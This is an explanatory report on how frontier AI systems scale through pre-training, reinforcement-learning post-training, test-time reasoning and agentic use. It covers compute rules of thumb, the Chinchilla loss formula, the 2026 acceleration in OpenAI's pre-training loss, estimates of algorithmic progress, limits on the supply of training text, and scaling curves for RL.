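# How pre-training, post-training, test-time compute and agentic deployment scale together in frontier AI

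## What is being scaled, and how progress is measured

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that predicts text using billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers improve these systems largely by scaling, which means putting more computation and data through methods that already work. Until about 2024, they mostly scaled pre-training, by training bigger models on more text. They now also spend heavily on post-training, in which models learn by trial and error; test-time compute, in which models reason at length before answering; and agentic scaling, in which models act over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser.

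All four use compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation.

### One model, from first training to work

A hypothetical model makes the stages easier to compare. It has a trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion of them for any one token (a chunk of text, often a word or part of one). Many large models have this design, called a mixture of experts, in which a small routing component picks the blocks of parameters that run for each token. The other 900 billion take up memory but require no arithmetic for that token. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that picking one and repeating the step produces a passage.

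Pre-training starts from random weights. The model processes a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make that probability higher. After 20 trillion tokens, the developer has a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge and continues any text plausibly but answers questions unreliably. A further stage, mid-training, runs the same algorithm on more specialised material such as long documents, as machine-learning researcher and author Sebastian Raschka describes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*.

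The cost of all this follows from counting operations. To process one token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a single pass through the network costs 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training also needs a pass backwards, to work out how each weight should change, and that costs about 4 more. Hence two rules of thumb:

- training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
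- generating compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

For the invented model, pre-training comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Post-training further adjusts the pre-trained weights, using different material. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. In the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The Chinese developer Z.ai put its GLM-5 of February 2026 through fine-tuning and then three rounds of RL, for reasoning, agent work and general use, according to Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. RL takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token of an attempt and about 6 for each token then used in the update. Developers can also run RL for longer. Lambert told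 the Lex Fridman Podcast that his team released a model of about 30 billion parameters after five days of RL, continued the run for another three and a half weeks, and released a notably better version.

Answering a user's question does not change the finished model's weights, so nothing it works out for one user is stored there for the next. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes the invented model 2 × 10¹¹ × 500, or 10¹⁴ FLOP. If it first writes out 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the compute rises about a hundredfold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP. That multiple is realistic. Kari Briski writes in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, a post for the chip company NVIDIA, that hard queries take over 100 times the compute of a single quick pass.

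An agent is the same finished model run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The weights still stay fixed, but the commands can change files, databases and accounts in the outside world. A job in which the invented model reads and writes a total of five million tokens uses about 10¹⁸ FLOP, since reading a new token takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing one. Ten copies doing one such job each use ten times as much.

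Both rules are rough. They leave out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the input, so they underestimate the compute used in long agent runs in particular. They also don't measure cost, because the same number of operations can cost very different amounts on different chips.

Dividing one rule by the other cancels out model size and leaves a simple threshold: serving a model overtakes pre-training it in total compute once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the invented model, that is 60 trillion tokens, which 100 million people using 10,000 tokens a day would reach in two months. Raschka therefore treats the choice between training and reasoning as a calculation. Training is a fixed cost that provides a capability for as long as the model stays on the market, while longer reasoning adds a cost to every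 query, so the better choice depends on how many queries arrive before a successor replaces the model. The cost per query can change over that time, however. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that the dollar price of any given level of capability falls quickly.

### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from an input such as compute, data or model size. Lambert's technical definition on the podcast is narrower, covering only power laws that relate compute and data to how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For example, if ten times the compute cuts prediction error by 10%, another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 10%. The fitted formulas also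 include a floor that the error cannot go below.

For RL and test-time compute, researchers usually draw a different chart, with benchmark score on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step is a tenfold increase. OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, made such charts famous in September 2024. They show roughly straight lines, which can look more encouraging than they should, because each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If a score of 40% costs $1 million and 50% costs $10 million, then 60% costs $100 million and 70% costs $1 billion. The line must also bend somewhere, because no score can exceed 100%.

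If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, a developer whose compute grows tenfold every few years will see only steady progress. A straight line on a plot of performance over time can therefore hide spending that multiplies year after year.

Developers use such a law to plan. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare explains that if they know the effect of doubling compute, they can predict next year's models and the resources those models will need. According to Lambert, leaders of AI companies like to point out that the pre-training relationship has held over 13 orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of ten trillion. Lambert thinks the relationship is unlikely to stop holding. He treats what users gain from a lower prediction error as a separate question, which the law does not cover.

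### Three measures of progress

Pre-training loss is the error in that original law. It averages, over a body of unseen text, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at one tenth, it adds 2.30. An average loss of 2.0 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens. This number is called the perplexity, so loss is the same as log-perplexity. Loss is precise and hard to saturate, but it depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens, so figures from different laboratories are rarely comparable. It also describes only the base model, so it doesn't measure what RL, reasoning and tools add later.

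Epoch AI combines finished models' scores on many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark together with the ability of each model, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has the highest score, 162. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI.

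A difference of a point or two on the ECI means little, because the 90% interval around a recent top model spans about six points. A larger problem is that ECI scores alone don't show which of the four kinds of scaling produced a gain. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, scores 133. DeepSeek-R1, which the company made from the same base model a month later by adding RL and long reasoning, scores 140. That gain equals more than a year of progress at the older rate, and it required no new pre-training run. GPT-5.5 scores 159 and its Pro version, which uses more compute on each answer, scores 162, although their intervals overlap.

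The time horizon is the measure most directly related to agents' work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of four hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, though the agent itself may finish in ten minutes. Most paid work requires higher reliability, and the horizon at 80% is much shorter. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic graders, which much real work lacks, and METR has too few tasks long enough to measure the strongest models.

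None of these measures includes cost, so two models with the same ECI or time horizon can differ a hundredfold in the cost of reaching that result.

### Four laws, or three, or one

The list of four comes from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. In January 2025 it had three entries. NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck*, from that month's trade show in Las Vegas, has the heading "From one to three scaling laws" and adds post-training and test-time scaling to the original law of pre-training. In the show's keynote, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, placed agents under the third law, calling agentic AI "a perfect example of test-time scaling", as Kinney (2025) reported in *NVIDIA charts a course from agentic AI to physical AI*. A year later, Computer Weekly's account of the company's briefing for the 2026 show still had three laws.

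NVIDIA began to count agentic systems as a fourth scaling law in March 2026. A video in Huang's keynote on 16 March still referred to three scaling laws "and now Agentic systems" (NVIDIA, 2026), but Computer Weekly (2026) reported the company's phrase "fourth scaling law" from the same conference. In an interview that month, Huang said, "I have four scaling laws" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). He argued that an agent can become a large team by starting any number of sub-agents, and compared this to NVIDIA, which can grow far more easily by hiring people than by scaling up its chief executive. He called this "kind of like multiplying AI". He added that the agents' experience will flow back into pre-training, and that in the end intelligence "is gonna scale by one thing, and that's compute".

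NVIDIA sells compute, so it stands to gain if a fourth scaling law gives customers another reason to buy. On the day of the keynote, NVIDIA (2026) announced a new family of chips for these four phases. (Huang has since left; NVIDIA announced his resignation on 12 November 2026.) The commercial interest does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask what the fourth law consists of. In the interview, he offered only the comparison with hiring, with no curve or formula. Descriptions from within NVIDIA also divide the phases differently. An NVIDIA page for developers puts agents and reinforcement learning together in the newest wave, as two things that "scale actions", and Briski lists one technique, sampling several answers and keeping the best, under both post-training and test-time scaling.

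People who train models tend to count fewer scaling axes. Lambert counts three: the size of the model and its dataset, the length of RL training, and the number of tokens the model generates on a problem. He doesn't give agents a separate axis because he attributes their skill with tools almost entirely to RL. Raschka counts two, training and inference (running a finished model), which differ in whether the weights change.

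Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to treating pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL) as one kind of scaling. "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training," he told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that his basic view has not changed since 2017 and that he still thinks the same seven inputs matter, including compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that scales.

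Huang and Amodei differ partly in the labels they use. Huang's list sorts the workloads that a data centre runs, while Amodei describes a common cause behind the curves, so both could be right. But the labels obscure two questions that do have answers. The first is whether the four are separate laws, so that a developer could scale one alone and keep gaining, or whether each stalls without the others. The second is whether they form a loop, as Huang expects, in which the work of today's agents makes the next model better or brings it sooner.

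## Pre-training: compute, data and prediction loss

Pre-training is the oldest of the four kinds of scaling and has the best-tested formula. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their fits also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers of large models followed this guidance for the next two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

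In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that that recipe was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same compute on far less text.

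### The formula

Hoffmann's team summarised its results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss per token on unseen text
- N is the number of parameters
- D is the number of training tokens
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because some text (the name of a stranger in a novel, say) is impossible to predict
- A/N^α is the error that comes from the model being finite, and B/D^β the error that comes from the data being finite
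- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a chart in the paper and found that these constants fitted them badly. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Unlike the published constants, these are consistent with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

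The invented model from the previous section has 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The equation describes dense models, in which every parameter runs for every token, so this example treats the model as dense. With the corrected constants, the size term is 0.072 and the data term is 0.028, which puts the loss 0.100 above the floor of 1.82. If the developer has ten times the compute and splits it evenly between size and data, each grows by √10, or about 3.16 times. The size term falls to 0.048 and the data term to 0.019, so the reducible loss falls from 0.100 to 0.067, a cut of a third (30% with the original constants). Halving the reducible loss would take about 50 times the compute.

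Total loss, however, falls only from 1.92 to 1.89, less than 2%, for a tenfold increase in compute. Because this is an average over all tokens, it doesn't show where the gain lies. Any large model finds most tokens easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase. The remaining room for improvement is largely in tokens that depend on knowing an obscure fact or following an argument.

Hoffmann's ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Smaller models need less compute for each token they generate, so developers train them on far more text than the ratio specifies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models exceed the ratio by up to a hundredfold, and attribute this to the compute that reinforcement learning and deployment need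 later. The invented model is trained on 200 tokens per active parameter, ten times the ratio.

### A stall, then a sharp fall

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at that point, in February 2025. It was expensive to run, and smaller models with reasoning training beat it at mathematics and programming. Many observers concluded that pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Sebastian Raschka disagreed at the time, and his *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) repeats his view that pre-training work had merely become boring while reinforcement learning drew the attention. Neither side had much evidence, because the leading laboratories kept their loss figures secret.

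OpenAI broke with that on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published the company's record of base-model loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to argue for shared safety limits based on such figures. Pachocki regards training a language model as training a data compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the number of bits per token that a perfect coding scheme would need, given the model's predictions. The invented model's loss of 1.92 corresponds to 2.8 bits. A token of English takes up about four characters, or 32 bits uncompressed, so that model could in principle compress English text to about a twelfth of its size.

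OpenAI's loss series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted this series with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. These slopes imply a drop of roughly 0.07 over about the first three years and about 0.12 over the next nine months. The nine-month drop equals a fall of about 11% in perplexity.

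*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Steady gains began with GPT-5.3. The exception is GPT-4.5, whose loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model.

Both sides of the 2025 argument had a point. The scaling law still held for GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than the models OpenAI released during the rest of that year. But OpenAI's later products went back to base models with about the same loss as GPT-4, and Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

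Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. METR then compared the two companies, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written, human-edited Swedish summary of METR's posts. The decline in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before, while Anthropic's had kept declining. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

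### How much of the acceleration is real?

The factor of seven is uncertain. It comes from fitting two joined lines, which have four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break), to at most 13 points, few of them after the break. Techkoll reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. If GPT-4.5 already matched GPT-5.5, then part of the fall in loss in 2026 brought OpenAI's mainstream models back to a level that the company had reached a year earlier, and a chart of its best loss to date would bend later than February 2026.

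The shape could also be an artefact, which Mowshowitz reports is a concern of the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts it but concedes that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. He also mentions that the series may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. By a rough calculation, if tokens became 5% longer on average, a loss of 0.90 under the old tokenizer would correspond to about 0.945 under the new one. That increase of 0.045 would cancel two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change could therefore make the loss trend in 2023–2025 look flatter than it was and inflate METR's ratio. It could not produce the 2026 drop, which came long after the switch,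 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting loss per character or per byte.

OpenAI's choice of test data is also a reason for doubt, because every point in the series measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code. If the company put more or better code into its training data in 2026, the loss on this sample would fall faster than the loss on novels or medical papers. Raschka expects further gains from unglamorous decisions such as the share of code in the training mix. A gain from such a change would be real, and valuable to a company that sells coding agents, but narrower than a general acceleration. Anthropic's curve also bends, which is some evidence against both explanations, because a quirk of OpenAI's tokenizer or code sample would not appear in another company's data. The evidence is modest because the bend in Anthropic's curve is much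 weaker.

The most detailed rival explanation comes from a comment on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), which treats the fall as real but much less mysterious. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. It then solved its technical problems, applied the ordinary improvements that human researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and used a stock of chips that had kept growing. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another large run, which usually takes three to four months. gw argues that this should be the default explanation and that METR was wrong to leave it out, but does not insist that it is what happened.

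Hoffmann's equation can be used to check whether a backlog of postponed improvements would be big enough to lower the loss by 0.12. With the corrected constants and compute split well between model size and data, reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.178. The irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, so the compute needed depends on what we assume. If 0.5 of the loss was reducible at the start of 2026, a fall of 0.12 needs about five times the effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. If only 0.3 was reducible, it needs about 18 times. By one common estimate, discussed below, better methods multiply effective compute by slightly less than three each year, so two years of postponed improvements would multiply it by about eight. That is more than enough in the first case, but in the second OpenAI would also have had to increase its training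 compute to at least double, which is not much for a company that had been adding chips for two years.

The same calculation for the earlier period supports the same conclusion. Loss fell by 0.07 between GPT-3.5 and early 2026, which corresponds to only two or three times the effective compute in over three years. Industry growth in chips and methods would have allowed far more, so OpenAI was evidently not putting most of its gains into the base models it released. The exponents come from general text and may differ for code, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong before a backlog of such gains looked too small.

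METR points out that, under standard scaling laws, the decline in loss should slow. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, reducible loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so the absolute drop gets smaller each year. A steeper line therefore requires something to have changed, and a backlog could explain it, but only until the delayed work is done. If the commenter is right, OpenAI's loss should then return to a gentler slope, whereas the decline should stay steep if AI systems are speeding up pre-training research. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects something closer to the second outcome, with a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027 and AI contributing to them. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which METR left out of its fit. Mowshowitz notes that its loss is clearly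 lower than GPT-6.2's, but this one model cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the backlog may not yet be exhausted.

It is also unclear how much the lower loss has improved capabilities, since neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own equivalent shows a break in early 2026. On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. They suggest that models differ in how well they use the tokens they generate while working, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on the base model and on token use in different proportions over time. The dates fit this explanation, since the capability index rose quickly after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat until early 2026.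 Lorica cites an extreme case from that period, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

### More compute, or better use of it

A lower loss can come from using more compute or from using it more efficiently. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the two. Without such a chart, outsiders have to estimate algorithmic efficiency from models whose compute they know or can guess.

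*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard attempt to measure this progress. It replaces N and D in Hoffmann's equation with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year. A 2020 model with a billion parameters might then count as equivalent to a 2015 model with many billions. Ho and colleagues fitted the modified equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on standard test texts. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The 90% interval for the halving time is very wide, from 2 to 22 months.

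Better methods produced an estimated 22,000-fold cumulative gain in compute efficiency over 2014–2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it accounted for slightly under two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues treat the 22,000-fold figure with caution because their data don't directly show a saving that large. Some innovations help only above a certain scale, while others stop helping as scale increases.

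Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, centres his critique on that scale dependence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He imagines that the field adopts the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2018 and then invents nothing more. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with scale. If that advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the method of Ho and colleagues would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had not changed. Drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes thinks that two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the switch to Hoffmann's ratio of data to model size, explain most of the measured trend. He estimates that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold improvement,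 or around 30% a year. The largest of these is the mixture-of-experts design, which accounts for a factor of two or three.

Byrnes is just as sceptical of Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and suspects double counting. If a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed, and buying more causes congestion that cuts this to 40%, engineers who bring it back to 60% have achieved a real speed-up of 1.5 times. But anyone who has already counted the new chips in full would be counting that speed-up twice if they also treated it as progress in algorithms. Such gains are also limited, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and finds it odd to be correcting Amodei, who knows the subject far better. But neither his argument about this limit nor his argument about the transformer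 depends on experience.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, some 600 times as much. He guesses that better data accounts for the largest factor, 8, with 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. He chose the factors so that they multiply to 600.

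Patel and Han tested that split experimentally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known training recipe and a public body of text, trained models with combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare losses because the training texts differed. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of improvements in model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so newer data helped an old recipe about as much as a new one. Their 2019 text was about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later collections draw on the whole web, with trained classifiers picking the documents that improve a model most.

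Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than Ho and colleagues estimated, and the separate gains are close to Byrnes's guesses of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms. But 10¹⁹ FLOP is about a millionth of the compute in a frontier run, and Patel and Han explain why the result may not hold at that scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from clean text, while a large one can still learn from mediocre text. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of much research on models, which mainly made very large runs possible. Training at scale used to become unstable, run out of memory or become extremely slow. An innovation that prevents these problems may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but still be indispensable at 10²⁵.

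Estimates based on finished models are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. This estimate is based on benchmark scores, which reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also raise, so it probably covers much more than pre-training. A good part of the range from 1.3 to 6 comes from what each estimate includes. Estimates that count only changes to the core algorithm are at the low end. Including data raises the figure to around two, and including everything that makes a finished model more capable for its compute raises it further.

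A company that knows its own training compute can better judge how much of its models' progress came from compute. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵. If that is roughly right, Anthropic trained some of the world's strongest models three years later with at most five times as much compute. In Hoffmann's equation, five times as much compute reduces reducible loss by only about a quarter.

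Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated the training compute of Claude models. This error also distorts the efficiency estimates, because anyone who overestimates a new model's compute will credit too little of its performance to better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories find better methods by running experiments, which use a great deal of compute outside the final training run.

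### The supply of text

If better data has driven so much of the progress, pre-training depends on text that people produce slowly. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all up between 2026 and 2032.

How soon developers run out of text depends on the size of their models. At Hoffmann's 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model of 15 trillion parameters. That would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, hundreds of times more than Kaplan reports for most of this year's Claude models. At 100 times Hoffmann's ratio, the excess that Patel and Han mention, a model of only 150 billion parameters would use up the same text, at 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The shortage therefore results largely from the preference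 for small models that are cheap to run. A developer that ran out of text could still lower its loss by training a larger model, but each use of that model would cost more.

Developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as new text, but that further passes help less and less. This diminishing benefit limits how selective a developer can be. A developer who kept only the best few per cent of the web would need dozens of passes over it in a large run, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works less well than using a bigger collection of lower average quality.

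Synthetic data, meaning text that models write for training, is the other way to get more data. Byrnes describes two forms. In one, a large model writes examples from which a smaller, cheaper model learns. In the other, a model reasons at length about a problem, and a new model trains on the result so that it can reach similar answers with less reasoning. Both make an existing ability cheaper to use, and Byrnes thinks this largely explains why the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling. It is less clear how either could improve the strongest model, which has no better model to learn from. Longer reasoning partly solves this, because a model can produce a better answer after working on a problem for an hour than it could give at once. Developers also pay human experts for new material, and Byrnes argues that they would not spend billions of dollars a year on it if it did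 not improve their best models.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they leave open whether it can enlarge a training collection without harming the model. They have no particular reason to think it can't. If its benefits are limited, however, they expect the main source of progress in pre-training to stall, because there is no new source of data comparable to the internet, and better filtering of the existing data can yield only limited gains.

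## Post-training: reinforcement learning at scale

RL requires the developer to provide tasks, a way to grade the model's attempts and a great deal of compute, but no additional human text.

### What happens in one step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up, which they ran at Meta. At each step, the system draws 48 maths problems and the model writes 16 rollouts for each, 768 in all. A program checks the final answers and awards +1 for a right one and −1 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for every rollout:

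advantage = reward of this rollout − average reward of the 16 rollouts on the same problem

If 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Most versions also rescale the advantages and limit how much one update can change the model. Generating the rollouts takes most of the hardware. In a standard run, 64 of the 80 chips generated text and the other 16 updated the weights.

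If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward is −1 and so is the average, which makes every advantage zero. The advantages are also zero if all 16 succeed. Such a group uses as much compute as any other but provides no training signal. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all 16 rollouts fail in 85% of groups. At once in a thousand, they all fail in 98%. RL therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and harder problems as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues dropped the zero-advantage groups from each batch and permanently retired any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the score the model eventually reached.

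Even a group of rollouts with mixed results provides little information per token, because one grade applies to thousands of tokens, including any detours in a successful rollout. Toby Ord quantifies this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model has an even chance of success. At a 90% success rate, it provides less than half a bit. A 10,000-token rollout therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token agent task provides at most 0.000001 bits per token. By contrast, Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits during most of pre-training.

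Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a grader that rewards partial progress can raise them. He adds that the bits differ in value, because whether a proof worked is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment seldom is.

### A curve with a ceiling

To measure the returns, Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000 and tested the model on them every 100 steps. They fitted the pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

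R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C
- R₀ is the starting pass rate
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain
- B sets how steeply the curve rises

In a hypothetical run with B = 1, the pass rate starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the midpoint, 40%, at 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). Four successive doublings of compute raise it to 47%, 52%, 56% and 58%, so each doubling adds less than the one before.

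The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, took 100,000. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of that run predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 64.5%, and the actual rate levelled off near 65%. A larger mixture-of-experts model also followed its predicted curve from 16,000 to 45,000 hours.

A power law, the standard formula for pre-training, did much worse on the same data. Fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the fit started at 5,000 hours, the predicted ceiling fell to 74%. Far beyond the midpoint, the S-curve becomes a power law that approaches A, but the two formulas differ earlier, when a developer wants the prediction.

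Extra compute is also used differently. In pre-training, it goes into a larger model and more text. In these RL runs, the model and the problems stayed fixed, and more compute meant more passes over the same problems, so the ceiling applies to one combination of model, problems and method. Calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing rollouts of 32,000 tokens, instead of the standard 14,000, slowed the early gains but led to a higher final score. The larger model overtook the small one's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that led in short runs had low ceilings and lost in long ones, which is a good reason to fit such curves before starting a big run.

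Predicting the rest of an RL run from its first half is still modest compared with pre-training laws, which cover many orders of magnitude. Several studies from 2026 have tested how far this predictability extends. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (score against the logarithm of compute) to two RL runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The two fits were almost indistinguishable within the fitted range. Beyond it, the run on maths problems alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts held up well for maths but were less reliable for coding and planning.

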